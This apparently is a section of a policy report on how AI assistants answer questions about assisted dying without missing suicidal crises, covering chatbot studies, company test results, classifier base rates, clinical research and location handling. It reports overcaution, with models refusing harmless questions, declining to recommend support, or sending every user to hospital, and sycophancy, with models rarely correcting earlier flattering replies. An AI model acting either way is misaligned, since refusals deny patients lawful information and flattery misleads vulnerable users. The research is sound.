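Refusals of harmless questions are the easiest of these errors to test. Röttger and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe questions containing words that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. Meta's Llama 2, a widely used model at the time, refused more than a third of them. The paper concluded that models were reacting to individual words and missing the meaning of the sentence. Models have improved greatly since then, but a question about assisted dying is harder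 than the programmer's question because it really is about death.

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions, and 13 clinicians rated, on a five-level scale from very low to very high, the risk that a direct answer to each could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then put each question 100 times to each of three chatbots, using GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and sorted the 9,000 responses by whether the chatbot had answered directly.

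The chatbots mostly agreed with the clinicians at the extremes of risk. None of them directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between low, medium and high risk. After adjusting for risk level, Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics. ChatGPT often declined to recommend online support for someone with suicidal thoughts, which was too restrictive and had no safety benefit.

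Many questions about assisted dying would probably fall in that middle range. A clinician might rate "Who qualifies in Victoria?" as low risk and "Which country would accept me if I'm not terminally ill?" as much higher. The study suggests that the answer a patient got to either question could have depended on which company's app she used. But the models are now old, and the researchers asked each question on its own, without any surrounding conversation. They measured whether a chatbot answered, and a direct answer can still be inaccurate or unkind.

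Other studies from 2025 found errors in both directions. Lauderdale and colleagues gave chatbots descriptions of suicidal military veterans, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every one, however mild the case. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 commercial mental health chatbots with messages showing increasing suicide risk, and judged none of the responses adequate. A company that responds to such failures by making its assistant more cautious everywhere may end up with one that recommends hospital even in mild cases.

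Companies' own tests are more recent and cover longer conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic published results for its Claude 4.5 models and, for comparison, the older Opus 4.1.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply to a single message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Appropriate behaviour in a long conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
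| Recovery when an earlier model had already handled the conversation badly | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The low refusal rate may not apply to the woman in Perth. The harmless requests Anthropic tested covered topics such as suicide prevention research, and its published description does not mention assisted dying. The rate also doesn't count replies that answer her question but add an unnecessary warning. Anthropic ran these tests without Claude's usual system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the results don't show what a user would see in the finished app, which has standing instructions and a helpline banner.

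Of the four tests in the table, Opus 4.5 did worst on long conversations, falling short in 14% of them. Anthropic's checks cover both refusing too much and sharing too much, so a model that showed every user excessive concern could get the same score as one that was too forthcoming. A company writing rules for questions about assisted dying would need to count those failures separately, because correcting one can make the other more common.

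For the recovery test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared, in which they described mental health struggles or suicidal thoughts, and had the new model continue from the middle. The model treats the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction. Opus 4.5 changed direction successfully 91% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 succeeded only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%.

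Those two tests are not directly comparable, because Anthropic had not selected the second set of conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Even so, the gap is worrying for assisted dying. A calm discussion of whether to apply contains few of the signs of crisis that a model learns to respond to. It may look more like the ordinary conversations in which the assistant had been too agreeable, which Opus 4.5 rarely corrected. Anthropic attributes the result to a trade-off between warmth and flattery. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that users could find this excessive. A dying patient may need more warmth than most users, but flattery can also do them more harm.

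OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who graded replies on several mental health topics for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures may reflect disagreement about what a good reply is. Clinicians would probably disagree at least as much about assisted dying, since their professional bodies take different positions on it.

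Both companies have released much newer models since. For suicide and self-harm, a reviewer should check the system card, the detailed safety report that accompanies a release, for the exact model in use. In its October 2026 summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports on disordered eating, where a model must also distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary health questions. Opus 5.5 replied harmlessly to 95.64% of risky single messages sent through the developer service, slightly below its predecessor's 96.89%, and refused none of the harmless ones. Sonnet 5.5 misled users less than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight measures. On the eighth, which is relevant to assisted dying, it dodged sensitive political or social questions, or answered them too cautiously, slightly more often than most recent Claude models.

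### No direct test of assisted dying

No published test appears to check whether assistants answer practical questions about assisted dying correctly and kindly in different countries. The nearest studies examine related abilities. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 leading models 50 clinical decisions, ten times each, in January 2026, and compared their choices with those of physicians. In one case, a newborn might survive intensive care with severe disability. The models had to choose between fixed options, whereas a patient asking about assisted dying needs an explanation. The team tested a newer OpenAI model in July and concluded that each version has its own profile of values. A company therefore can't assume that test results for one version apply to the next.

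Another study, *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), looked for sycophancy in AI replies about dementia care, where staff sometimes deceive patients to keep them calm. It grades replies on whether they acknowledge the ethical difficulty, put the patient's wellbeing first, and warn against deceiving patients mainly to relieve pressure on staff. It rates tone separately, from critical to uncritically approving. A grader using a similar scheme would have caught the congratulations, while one who checked only for legal errors and method information would have missed them.

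Older studies of how chatbots answer end-of-life questions are now mainly of historical interest. In *Performance of Three Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agents in Defining End-of-Life Care Terms* (2025), six physicians scored definitions of terms such as "terminally ill" and "actively dying" from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing. Average accuracy ranged from 7.5 to 9 out of 10, but credibility, which the chatbots had to support with three references, averaged only 3. The definitions were written at the reading level of a second-year university student. Current assistants give much better references, but an exhausted patient on strong medication may still struggle with a correct answer written at that level.

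### How many people the errors could affect

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the rate has not changed, about 1.8 million of them would have such conversations each week.

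OpenAI did not explain how it counts someone who is planning a lawful assisted death. A patient in Toronto who writes "I've chosen the date" is stating an explicit plan to die, but may be doing so after two clinical assessments. Canada has roughly three times as many assisted deaths as suicides each year, though far more Canadians think about suicide than die by it. The share of worrying messages that concern a lawful process must therefore vary widely between countries, and no company appears to have published it.

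Even a very accurate classifier would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 95% of the 1.8 million people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each week it would miss 90,000 people and wrongly flag about 12 million, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. Dying patients who ask about the law would be a tiny fraction of those 12 million, but their words make them unusually likely to be wrongly flagged.

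Lowering the threshold would find more of the 90,000 but also produce more wrong flags. Whether engineers should lower it depends on what a flag does. If a flag adds a small banner beneath a complete answer, it does very little harm to a patient who didn't need it, and someone else may see the helpline number in time. If it replaces the answer, the assistant refuses a patient each time it flags one wrongly.

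## Telling a question about assisted dying from a suicidal crisis

An assistant is more likely to flag the wrong person if people asking about assisted dying closely resemble people in a suicidal crisis. Suicide prevention specialists disagree about whether a request for assisted dying differs in kind from a suicidal crisis, and studies of dying patients offer some support to each side. An assistant usually has only what the user types, which is much less information than the researchers in those studies had.

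### Whether assisted dying is a kind of suicide

The best-known argument that assisted dying differs in kind from suicide is the American Association of Suicidology's *Statement Clarifying the Distinction Between “Suicide” and “Physician Aid in Dying”*, issued in October 2017. It lists fifteen differences. According to the association, a suicide ends a life that could have continued indefinitely, while a patient who asks a doctor for aid in dying is already dying and typically "wants desperately to live". People who die by suicide are often isolated and in despair, while patients who use the legal process usually die at home with their families, who tend to grieve less severely. The association also cited Dutch studies in which patients gave up about 3.3 weeks of life on average. It concluded that deaths from physician aid in dying should not count as suicides.

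Some of the fifteen differences, such as those in death certificates and the cost of investigations, exist because legislators decided to treat the deaths differently, not because of the person's state of mind. The most persuasive difference, that the patient is already dying, comes from American law and does not apply to a Canadian on the second track or a Dutch psychiatric patient. The association also accepted that some terminally ill patients' requests could resemble conventional suicide, and that prevention services might then have a role.

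The statement had less support among specialists than its title suggests. Battin, the philosopher who coordinated the drafting, describes the process in *Development of the AAS Statement on “Suicide” and “Physician Aid in Dying”* (2019). Eight members interested in the subject wrote the first version, and she then asked for comments from five experts who might object. Nobody rejected it outright, but some contributors did not fully support the result. Battin says it was not a consensus policy in the usual sense.

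Disability activists from Not Dead Yet, a group that opposes assisted dying, protested at the association's next annual conference. In an article reproduced in the group's *Good Old News*, the activist Meghan Schrader objects that society offers suicide prevention to non-disabled people and death to disabled people. She also reports that a Quebec court cited the statement in 2019 when it extended assisted dying to people who were not near death, although the association had written about the terminally ill.

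On 24 February 2023 the American Association of Suicidology's executive committee approved a notice, *AAS Update on Physician Assisted Death Previous Statement* (2023), announcing that it had "retired" the 2017 statement and that a task force would decide on any future position. Not Dead Yet's article calls this a retraction, but the notice gives no reason and does not say the statement was wrong. The association's undated *Medical Assistance in Dying* page still describes suicide and assisted dying as different phenomena with "an undetermined amount of overlap". A company should not cite the 2017 statement as the profession's current view, or its retirement as proof of the opposite view.

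The International Association for Suicide Prevention has since moved closer to the critics. Its *IASP Position Statement on Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia* (2025) describes a strong potential for "overlap or equivalence" between suicide and assisted dying, particularly when death is not imminent. The association wants prevention workers to give everyone who expresses a wish to die the same quality of help, whether or not they qualify for assisted dying. It also opposes assisted dying for people whose suffering comes solely from mental illness, because nobody can reliably predict which of them will improve.

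Some psychiatrists doubt that assessors can tell people requesting assisted dying from suicidal people, even in person. Gaind (2025), in *Assessing suicidality assessments in physician assisted death applications*, compared assessors' guidance with research on suicide risk. He concluded that most of the features said to distinguish the two groups apply equally to both, and that looking for impulsiveness or a plan to act alone does not filter out suicidal applicants. The paper, a short conference abstract, does not estimate how many applicants assessors misjudge. A Quebec comparison described in *Exploring multiple levels of suffering and suicide prevention* found similar motives among people requesting assisted dying and people thinking about suicide, including a sense of being trapped and multiple losses.

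But similar motives don't make two decisions the same. A man who refuses dialysis may also feel trapped, and few people would call his refusal suicide. Supporters of assisted dying can fairly say that a dying patient's despair is sometimes an accurate view of her situation. *What is Wrong with the American Association of Suicidology Statement?* (Szabat and Piasecki, 2023) objects to the other half of that contrast, arguing that the 2017 distinction depends on questionable standards of objectivity and rationality.

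An AI company doesn't have to settle this argument, because an assistant can explain who qualifies for assisted dying and still respond to signs of danger in the same person. Even the 2017 statement left a role for suicide prevention in the overlapping cases, and the international association's demand for equal help doesn't require anyone to hide the law from a patient.

### Depression and the will to live

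Some people who request assisted dying are depressed and many are not, which complicates the assistant's task. Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2008), in *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians’ aid in dying*, studied 58 Oregonians, most of them terminally ill, who had asked a doctor for aid in dying or contacted an organisation that helps people obtain it. A psychologist assessed them with a questionnaire and a standard diagnostic interview. A psychiatrist then listened to the recordings, mixed with those of 19 dying patients who had made no such request, so that knowing who had made one would not influence the diagnosis.

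Fifteen of the 58 participants met the study's criteria for depression. Of the 18 who were known to have received a prescription under Oregon's law before they died, three had been depressed when interviewed, and all three died under the law within two months. None of the three had seen a mental health professional before the study. One was later treated and was no longer depressed when she died. Depression alone does not disqualify a patient, so the three may still have met the law's conditions. Only 28% of the eligible people contacted through the organisation took part, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

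The researchers also asked participants how strongly they wanted to die, on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who received a prescription averaged 1.5, compared with 4.7 for those who died without one. Doctors may have turned down the more distressed patients, or those patients may have been too ill to finish the process. Either way, many people who received a prescription did not express a strong wish to die soon.

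*The Wish to Hasten Death and Death Anxiety* (Li, Aguiar and colleagues, 2025) is a Canadian study that followed 330 patients with advanced cancer, of whom 44 requested medical assistance in dying and 16 received it. Only 21% of those who received it had a strong wish to hasten death, and patients' will to live was high on average in every group. This supports the American association's claim that such patients often want to live, although 16 people is a small group.

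Depression nevertheless makes a request more likely. *Euthanasia and depression* (van der Lee et al., 2005) followed 138 Dutch cancer patients with an estimated three months or less to live. At the start, 32 had depressed mood, and 30 of the 138 later explicitly requested euthanasia. Patients with depressed mood were 4.1 times as likely to ask (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 8.5). Since they made up less than a quarter of the group, about half the requests could still have come from patients without depressed mood. An assistant will misjudge many people if it assumes either that every request is a symptom of depression or that a request is free of it.

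When a patient writes also matters, because the will to live can change sharply within hours. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. The typical change was under 10 millimetres, whether the ratings were twelve hours or thirty days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33.1 millimetres within twelve hours and 68.0 over thirty days. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general wellbeing best predicted the ratings, and doctors can sometimes improve all four.

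Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, collected daily ratings from 107 patients in Portugal and Spain for up to thirty days. They classed will to live as consistently high in 54% of patients, consistently low in 4%, falling in 22% and rising in 3%. They sorted patients by fitting a straight line to each person's ratings, which smooths out bad nights like those Chochinov and colleagues recorded. An assistant may well be talking to a patient on one of those nights, and it has no earlier ratings to compare with what she writes.

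Researchers do not agree on how common the wish to hasten death is. *The Wish to Hasten Death in Patients With Life-Limiting Conditions* (Rodríguez-Prat, Pergolizzi and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 earlier reviews and 35 further studies, and finds that the figures depend on how researchers word the question and where they set the cut-off. It proposes a continuum based on how closely thoughts of dying are linked to action.

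*Beyond the surface* (2026) suggests that people do not simply move along such a line. Thurn, Chiò and colleagues questioned 121 people with ALS in five European countries. Fifteen had a marked wish to die sooner, and 34 could imagine ending their lives because of the disease, but only 11 were in both groups. The wish to die sooner was associated with loneliness and a reduced sense of meaning. Being able to imagine ending one's life was not linked to depression scores, perhaps because some people wanted to keep the option open. A classifier that treats "I wish this were over" as a milder version of "I could see myself ending it" may therefore rank some patients wrongly.

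### People who belong to both groups

*A Life Disrupted* (Pesut, Thorne and colleagues, 2025) draws on three interviews about Canada's second track for assisted dying with each of seven people in British Columbia who had chronic pain, mental illness, neurological disease or complex syndromes. All seven saw assisted dying as clearly different from suicide and usually preferable to it. They associated suicide with secrecy and trauma, and assisted dying with open discussion and a chance to say goodbye.

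The same interviews show that a person can be both suicidal and interested in assisted dying. Participants thought some people whose suffering had become too much would see suicide as the only option left if they could not get an assisted death. One said that passive, long-lasting suicidal thoughts had no good treatment. Another said they might consider an assisted death if their spouse were gone and their finances got worse. Participants also feared being reported and held against their will, and one thought applying for assisted dying would make it safer to speak openly. The seven participants were volunteers who had not applied, so they cannot represent everyone who does, but their answers show why a user might describe suicidal thoughts in the language of an application for assisted dying.

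Someone who has formally applied for assisted dying may still be in immediate danger. Schweren, Rasing and colleagues (2025), in *Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People*, examined 397 applications based on psychiatric suffering from people under 24. The applicants withdrew 47% of them, and the national centre that assesses such cases rejected 45%. Twelve applications (3.0%) ended in an assisted death, while 17 (4.3%) ended because the applicant died by suicide, and these suicides happened at every stage of the process. Young psychiatric patients are a very small and unusual group, so nobody should apply the 4.3% to people with cancer. But a company would be mistaken to switch off its crisis response whenever a user mentions an application.

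### What an assistant can learn from a conversation

Mentioning a diagnosis and a care team suggests that a user is asking a medical question. A woman in Perth who mentions her oncologist and her prognosis is probably telling the truth, but the assistant can't check, and serious illness itself raises the risk of suicide. Leaving out a diagnosis is only weak evidence of a suicidal crisis, because many patients ask the practical question first.

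Interest in the official process is better evidence that a question is about assisted dying rather than a sign of a suicidal crisis. Someone who asks which form to use, who can witness it and how long the assessment takes is asking about a procedure that involves other people and takes time. The Dutch figures show the limits of this evidence. A person can also start with the official process and turn to something else after learning that she does not qualify.

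Urgency is worrying when the user is talking about dying tonight. But dying patients also have deadlines, especially those who may lose the capacity to ask, so "How quickly can this happen?" is an ordinary question from someone with a brain tumour. Calm wording doesn't prove that a user is safe, because some people plan a suicide over a long period. One of the Canadian participants said he had learned to look untroubled while struggling badly, and that people then missed how ill he was.

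Secrecy is also a warning sign, but it can have innocent explanations. In Thurn and colleagues' study, seven of the 34 people who could imagine ending their lives had not told the person caring for them. A patient in Manchester may keep quiet to protect his wife from prosecution, and one in Toronto may want to choose when to tell her children.

A request for method information is the most serious of these signals, and the assistant withholds that information whatever the reason for asking. But the person asking may not be in crisis. A patient whose application has been approved may ask what her death will be like because she is afraid of pain, and her clinician can answer that properly. The assistant should respond to her fear while declining to give details of the method.

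Recent loss, such as a break-up or a bereavement, is a familiar warning sign of suicide, but a progressive illness also brings one loss after another. Feeling like a burden is just as ambiguous. Saltz and Leibowicz list it among the linguistic markers of suicide risk, and Rodríguez-Prat and colleagues list it among the factors most often linked to the wish to hasten death. "They'd be better off without me" could come from someone in a suicidal crisis or someone asking about assisted dying, and it needs a reply in both cases.

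A user's age is a weak guide to whether they are in a suicidal crisis. A sixteen-year-old is unlikely to qualify for assisted dying almost anywhere, so the assistant has good reason to be more careful with her. Old age makes a medical reason for asking more plausible, but it doesn't make suicide unlikely. According to *Understanding death wishes in later life*, estimates of how many older people want to die vary greatly, largely because studies define and measure the wish differently.

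A user who writes about someone else is usually a relative who needs information. But she may be describing herself, or she may be exhausted and in danger while caring for that person. The assistant shouldn't accuse her of hiding anything, but it can also ask how she is coping.

Some statements that sound alarming don't express a wish to hasten death. A person who says "I'm ready to go" may have that wish, but may instead accept that death is near or hope to die naturally but soon. *An International Consensus Definition of the Wish to Hasten Death*, developed by 24 experts, distinguishes the wish from both of these attitudes.

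Combining the signals helps less than expected because they tend to occur together. A patient who mentions her oncologist often mentions a hospice too, and the second detail adds little to the first. The best predictor is past behaviour, particularly earlier suicide attempts, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to that history.

None of this amounts to an assessment of decision-making capacity. A doctor can meet the patient more than once, notice confusion, check whether her medicines are affecting her, and speak to her without her family in the room. Even then the judgement is hard. Ganzini and colleagues cite a survey of 321 Oregon psychiatrists in which only 6% were very confident that they could tell, in a single evaluation, whether a psychiatric disorder was impairing a patient's judgement. *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide* reports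 that American forensic psychiatrists surveyed in 1997 were divided over whether major depression should automatically mean that a patient was not competent, with 58% saying it should.

An assistant does not know who is typing, and a fluent message may have been written by a relative or another chatbot. It should never tell a user that she has or lacks mental capacity, and it doesn't need to decide this before explaining the law. Even a correct judgement about capacity would not show that she was safe.

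### How often a flag would be right

How often a classifier's flags are correct depends heavily on how many users are at risk. All numbers in the following calculations are illustrative.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 conversations about assisted dying, or 3%, involve an acute risk of suicide. A classifier with 95% sensitivity (the share of at-risk conversations it flags) and 90% specificity (the share of other conversations it does not flag) would flag 285 of the 300 and miss 15. It would also wrongly flag 970 of the other 9,700 conversations, so about 23% of its 1,255 flags would be correct.

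| Share at acute risk | Specificity | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 285 | 15 | 970 | 23% |
| 1% | 90% | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 950 | 50 | 900 | 51% |
| 3% | 70% | 285 | 15 | 2,910 | 9% |

The last row may be the most realistic warning. A classifier that scores 90% on ordinary conversations could do much worse on messages from dying patients.

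A flag with a 23% chance of being right is still useful because it raises the estimated risk from 3% to 23%. For people the classifier does not flag, the risk falls to 15 in 8,745, or about 0.17%. How the company should respond to a flag depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

### When to act

Let *p* be the probability that a user is at acute risk, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it does harm only when the user was not at risk. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when the second figure is larger, which means when

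*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The 3% in the example is above that, so on these numbers the assistant should act in an average conversation about assisted dying, even before any classifier has run. Once it has run, the risk is far above the threshold for flagged users and far below it for the others.

The factor of 50 is a value judgement, and it assumes that acting prevents the harm, but many actions prevent only a little of it. Suppose the assistant already answers the question and asks the user whether she is safe, and the company is considering whether to withhold the answer as well. If withholding it would prevent only one in 50 of the remaining harms, the expected benefit per person at risk would only equal the harm of one false alarm, and the threshold would rise to 50%. A flag that is right 23% of the time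 is far too unreliable to justify withholding the answer. Even one in 50 may be too high an estimate, since the answer contains no method information.

The threshold is much lower for a short question. If missing a suicidal user is 1,000 times as bad as asking someone who did not need it, and asking would prevent the harm, the threshold is a risk of about 0.1%, which is lower than the risk among the users whom the classifier did not flag. A question will not prevent every death, so the true threshold is higher, but the difference between the two responses is still very large. The first response should therefore be a direct, kind question alongside the information, because this does little harm when it is wrong.

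Most patients with advanced disease tolerate such questions well, and *Definition and validation of the nursing diagnosis label “wish to die”* reports that they considered the subject important to discuss even if they had no wish to die. But trained professionals asked them in person. An assistant that asked a student writing an essay whether they wished to die would only irritate them. The question makes most sense when users are writing about their own lives.

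Because everyone in their study was interested in an assisted death, Ganzini and colleagues counted suicidal thoughts as a symptom of depression only when a participant had them "aside from aid in dying". An assistant can make the same distinction. After explaining to the woman in Perth how to apply, it could ask: "Apart from applying for this, have you been having thoughts of ending your life yourself?" This lets her say that she is not safe, without implying that her application is unlawful or rash.

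If she says yes, the assistant should offer a crisis response while continuing to talk to her. If she says no, it can carry on without asking again in every reply. A "no" makes a crisis less likely but doesn't rule one out, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that someone can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation. If she later writes that she can't wait for the doctors, the assistant should ask again.

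## Deciding which country's rules and services apply

A question about assisted dying can involve more than one country's laws and services. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer lives in Toronto, is staying with her daughter in Warsaw, and asks whether a doctor can help her die. Canadian law determines whether she qualifies for assisted dying. If she is in immediate danger, she needs a Polish emergency number. If her daughter helps her die in Poland, the daughter risks prosecution there. An assistant that assumes a single country for each user will get at least one of these answers wrong.

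### How an assistant can tell where someone lives

| Signal | What it usually shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What the user says | Where she lives | Many users never say, and a daughter in Leeds may be asking about her father in Perth |
| Account country | Where she signed up or pays | It stays the same after she moves |
| Network address | Roughly where she is now | She may be travelling, or using a private network that reports another country |
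| Language | What she reads comfortably | English, French and Spanish each span many legal systems, and migrants often keep their first language |
| Device settings | Where she set up her phone | People rarely change the region after moving, and the clock alone can't tell Perth from Singapore |

Even knowing the right country may not be enough, since Oregon allows assisted dying and Texas does not. A network address can narrow the location to a city, but if an internet provider routes a northern Idaho patient's traffic through Spokane, he will appear to be in Washington, which has an assisted dying law. Canada has national eligibility rules, but the phone numbers for services and some rules about what doctors may say vary by province.

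When a question gives no other clue about the country, models tend to rely on the language it is written in. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven American and Chinese models 60 short questions about public rules and services, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. With no added instructions, the American models answered from American rules 29% of the time in English and from Chinese rules 43% of the time in Chinese. Many of the other replies compared countries or stayed general. Such replies mostly disappeared when the researchers told the models to give only one answer. Across all seven models, 74.5% of replies to English questions then used American rules, and 53.3% of replies to Chinese questions used Chinese rules.

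The prompts were bare phrases such as "legal protections against discrimination", so a real conversation would usually give the model more clues about the user's country. But people also ask about assisted dying in a single line. A Chinese speaker in Melbourne might be given the law of a country where euthanasia is illegal. An English speaker in Leeds might be given Oregon's six-month rule, and she could easily believe it applied to her, because the bill that MPs rejected in September also had a six-month limit.

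### What should change from place to place

Eligibility rules, official contacts and helplines have to be local, because the wrong ones are useless. An assistant should refuse to give method information in every country, because a method is just as dangerous where assisted dying is legal. It should also be equally kind to users wherever they are.

People can reasonably disagree about how frank an assistant should be about foreign law. A parliament that bans assisted dying usually does so to protect people, and a foreign company that tells every dying patient about Switzerland weakens that protection. But newspapers print the same facts, so hiding them mainly affects people who rely on the assistant. Answering a direct question about Swiss law seems easy to defend. It is harder to defend bringing up Switzerland with someone in Warsaw who has asked only about Poland. Telling her that laws differ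 between countries lets her decide whether to ask about other places.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that localization may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. It also promises that if a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected reply will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. A patient would then at least know to look elsewhere. These promises may soon be tested, since eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version adapted to the Emirates' law and culture.

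Doctors disagree about whether medical answers should vary by language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 348 professionals in medicine, language technology and anthropology. They chose whether a medical answer should be the same in every language or reflect the medical culture that goes with the language. Among the 170 medical respondents, 57% of those in the United States favoured adapting the answer, compared with 35% in Germany and 47% in Spain. The gap between the American and German groups was statistically significant, but only the German group differed clearly from an even split.

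The researchers then gave 11 open-weight models the same question and told them to answer as a doctor from each country. The models' answers showed no such variation by country. Prompted in English, the models chose consistency about 84% of the time, compared with 54% of the real medical respondents. Prompting in German lowered the figure to 69%, although the real German respondents were the most supportive of consistency. A company that wants to know what a country's doctors think will therefore need to survey them rather than rely on these models' answers.

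The survey had only 53 to 60 people in each national medical group, covered three rich Western countries, and used a forced choice that mixed up an answer's content with its phrasing. It also asked about language, which doesn't determine which assisted dying law applies. A Spanish speaker may live under Spain's statute, Colombia's court rulings or Uruguay's new law. An assistant can adapt its tone to her language, but it needs to know where she lives to get the law right.

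An AI model's opinions can also change with the language of the question. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how two small models of the time, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered when asked whether the law should punish assisted suicide. Both scored 1 in Japanese and −1 in English, and their Spanish and French scores were at or near the English score. Two patients in the same Tokyo ward could have got opposite opinions if one asked in Japanese and the other in English. Current models may not do this, but it is easy to check.

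### How helpline directories choose a number

ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, supplies the helplines that Claude shows. It also supplies those in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. Its directory lists more than 1,500 services. A product sends ThroughLine a country code, and can add a topic or preferred contact method. ThroughLine returns that country's verified helplines, ranked by an algorithm. According to ThroughLine's *Find A Helpline Widget Demo*, the ranking favours the helplines people are most likely to use. The company also offers a ready-made widget that loads the user's country by default.

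The country code is the only location that a ThroughLine request must contain, and the documentation lists no field for a state or province. This is enough to find a national suicide line, but not an assisted dying service, because the directory covers only crisis lines, and Australia and Canada run assisted dying services by state or province. A company therefore needs a second list, kept up to date, of official assisted dying and palliative care contacts for each state or province.

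A service must pass at least the seventh stage of a nine-point check to get into the directory. ThroughLine also tests phone numbers and asks helplines to confirm their details. Some countries have no helpline to list. Only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have one, and up to 52 countries have legal restrictions on suicide. An assistant needs a fallback for users in these places, such as emergency services, a local doctor or a trusted friend. Where attempted suicide is a crime, calling the authorities could save the user's life but also put her in legal danger.

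Other products do much worse. Most of the mental health chatbots that Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested gave American emergency numbers, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. Only just over half gave the right number even after the researchers supplied a location. This may be partly because models memorise numbers. OpenAI used to train ChatGPT itself to give 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and a directory's web address elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. If a helpline changes its number, a model trained this way can keep giving the old one until it is replaced, whereas a directory can be corrected the same day.

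A directory can still show the wrong helpline if it receives the wrong location. A patient who uses a VPN to hide her searches from her family may see a helpline for a country she has never visited. The product can help her notice and correct the error by showing the country's name beside the number and letting her choose a different country.

A service can help a user find a helpline without storing much about them. ThroughLine's *Privacy Policy* says that its public site, Find A Helpline, works out a visitor's city from their network address and removes part of the address before storing it. The policy doesn't cover what an AI company keeps, and a company that stores precise locations with conversations about dying holds far more sensitive data than Find A Helpline does.

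### Four ways to handle location

The simplest design is to withhold information about assisted dying everywhere and offer each user sympathy and a helpline. The assistant then needs the user's location only to choose the helpline, can't cite the wrong country's law, and can be tested against one set of expected answers. The company also runs little risk of breaking laws against encouraging suicide. But this design applies the strictest country's caution to patients in Perth and Toronto, who lose information about a public health service.

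A company could instead explain the rules on assisted dying everywhere and label each one with its country or state, such as "in Canada" or "in Oregon". Users in Warsaw and Toronto then get the same facts, the company collects no extra data, and a wrong guess about location does little harm because users can see where each rule applies. The legal risk is moderate. It is low in most of the places discussed here as long as the assistant doesn't encourage anyone or help with arrangements, but the company should take legal advice on countries that restrict information more broadly. The main drawback is that the answers are long, and an exhausted patient does not want to read the rules of eleven countries.

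Such replies are fairly easy to test, but a careless scoring scheme will reward unhelpful ones. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) gives its top score for legality to a reply that acknowledges that the law differs between countries, so "It depends where you live" would pass without helping the user.

Answering only for the detected location gives short, relevant replies when the detection is right. When it is wrong, the user may never notice, because "you can't apply for this" reads the same whether the assistant knew her country or guessed it. Access to information also becomes unequal, since someone using a VPN can see facts that the assistant hides from her neighbour. The company has to process users' locations, and its testers have to try each place with every combination of conflicting signals. *CrossLex* (2026), a legal test covering China, California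 and Germany, is a useful model because it includes wrong answers that apply another place's rule. Tests can also wrongly assume one country's law. Bui and colleagues describe a health benchmark that marked down breastfeeding advice for Indian women for leaving out American federal law.

Detecting a user's country could weaken a company's legal position, although companies may see it as the legally safest choice because each user gets only what local law allows. If a company has determined that a user is in a country where assistance is a crime and chosen its answer accordingly, it may find it harder to argue that it was only publishing general information. It also can't avoid local law by naming a more permissive country's law in its terms. Contract terms don't decide which criminal law applies, and of the terms for European consumers that *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined, all but DeepSeek's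 accepted that the consumer's local law applied.

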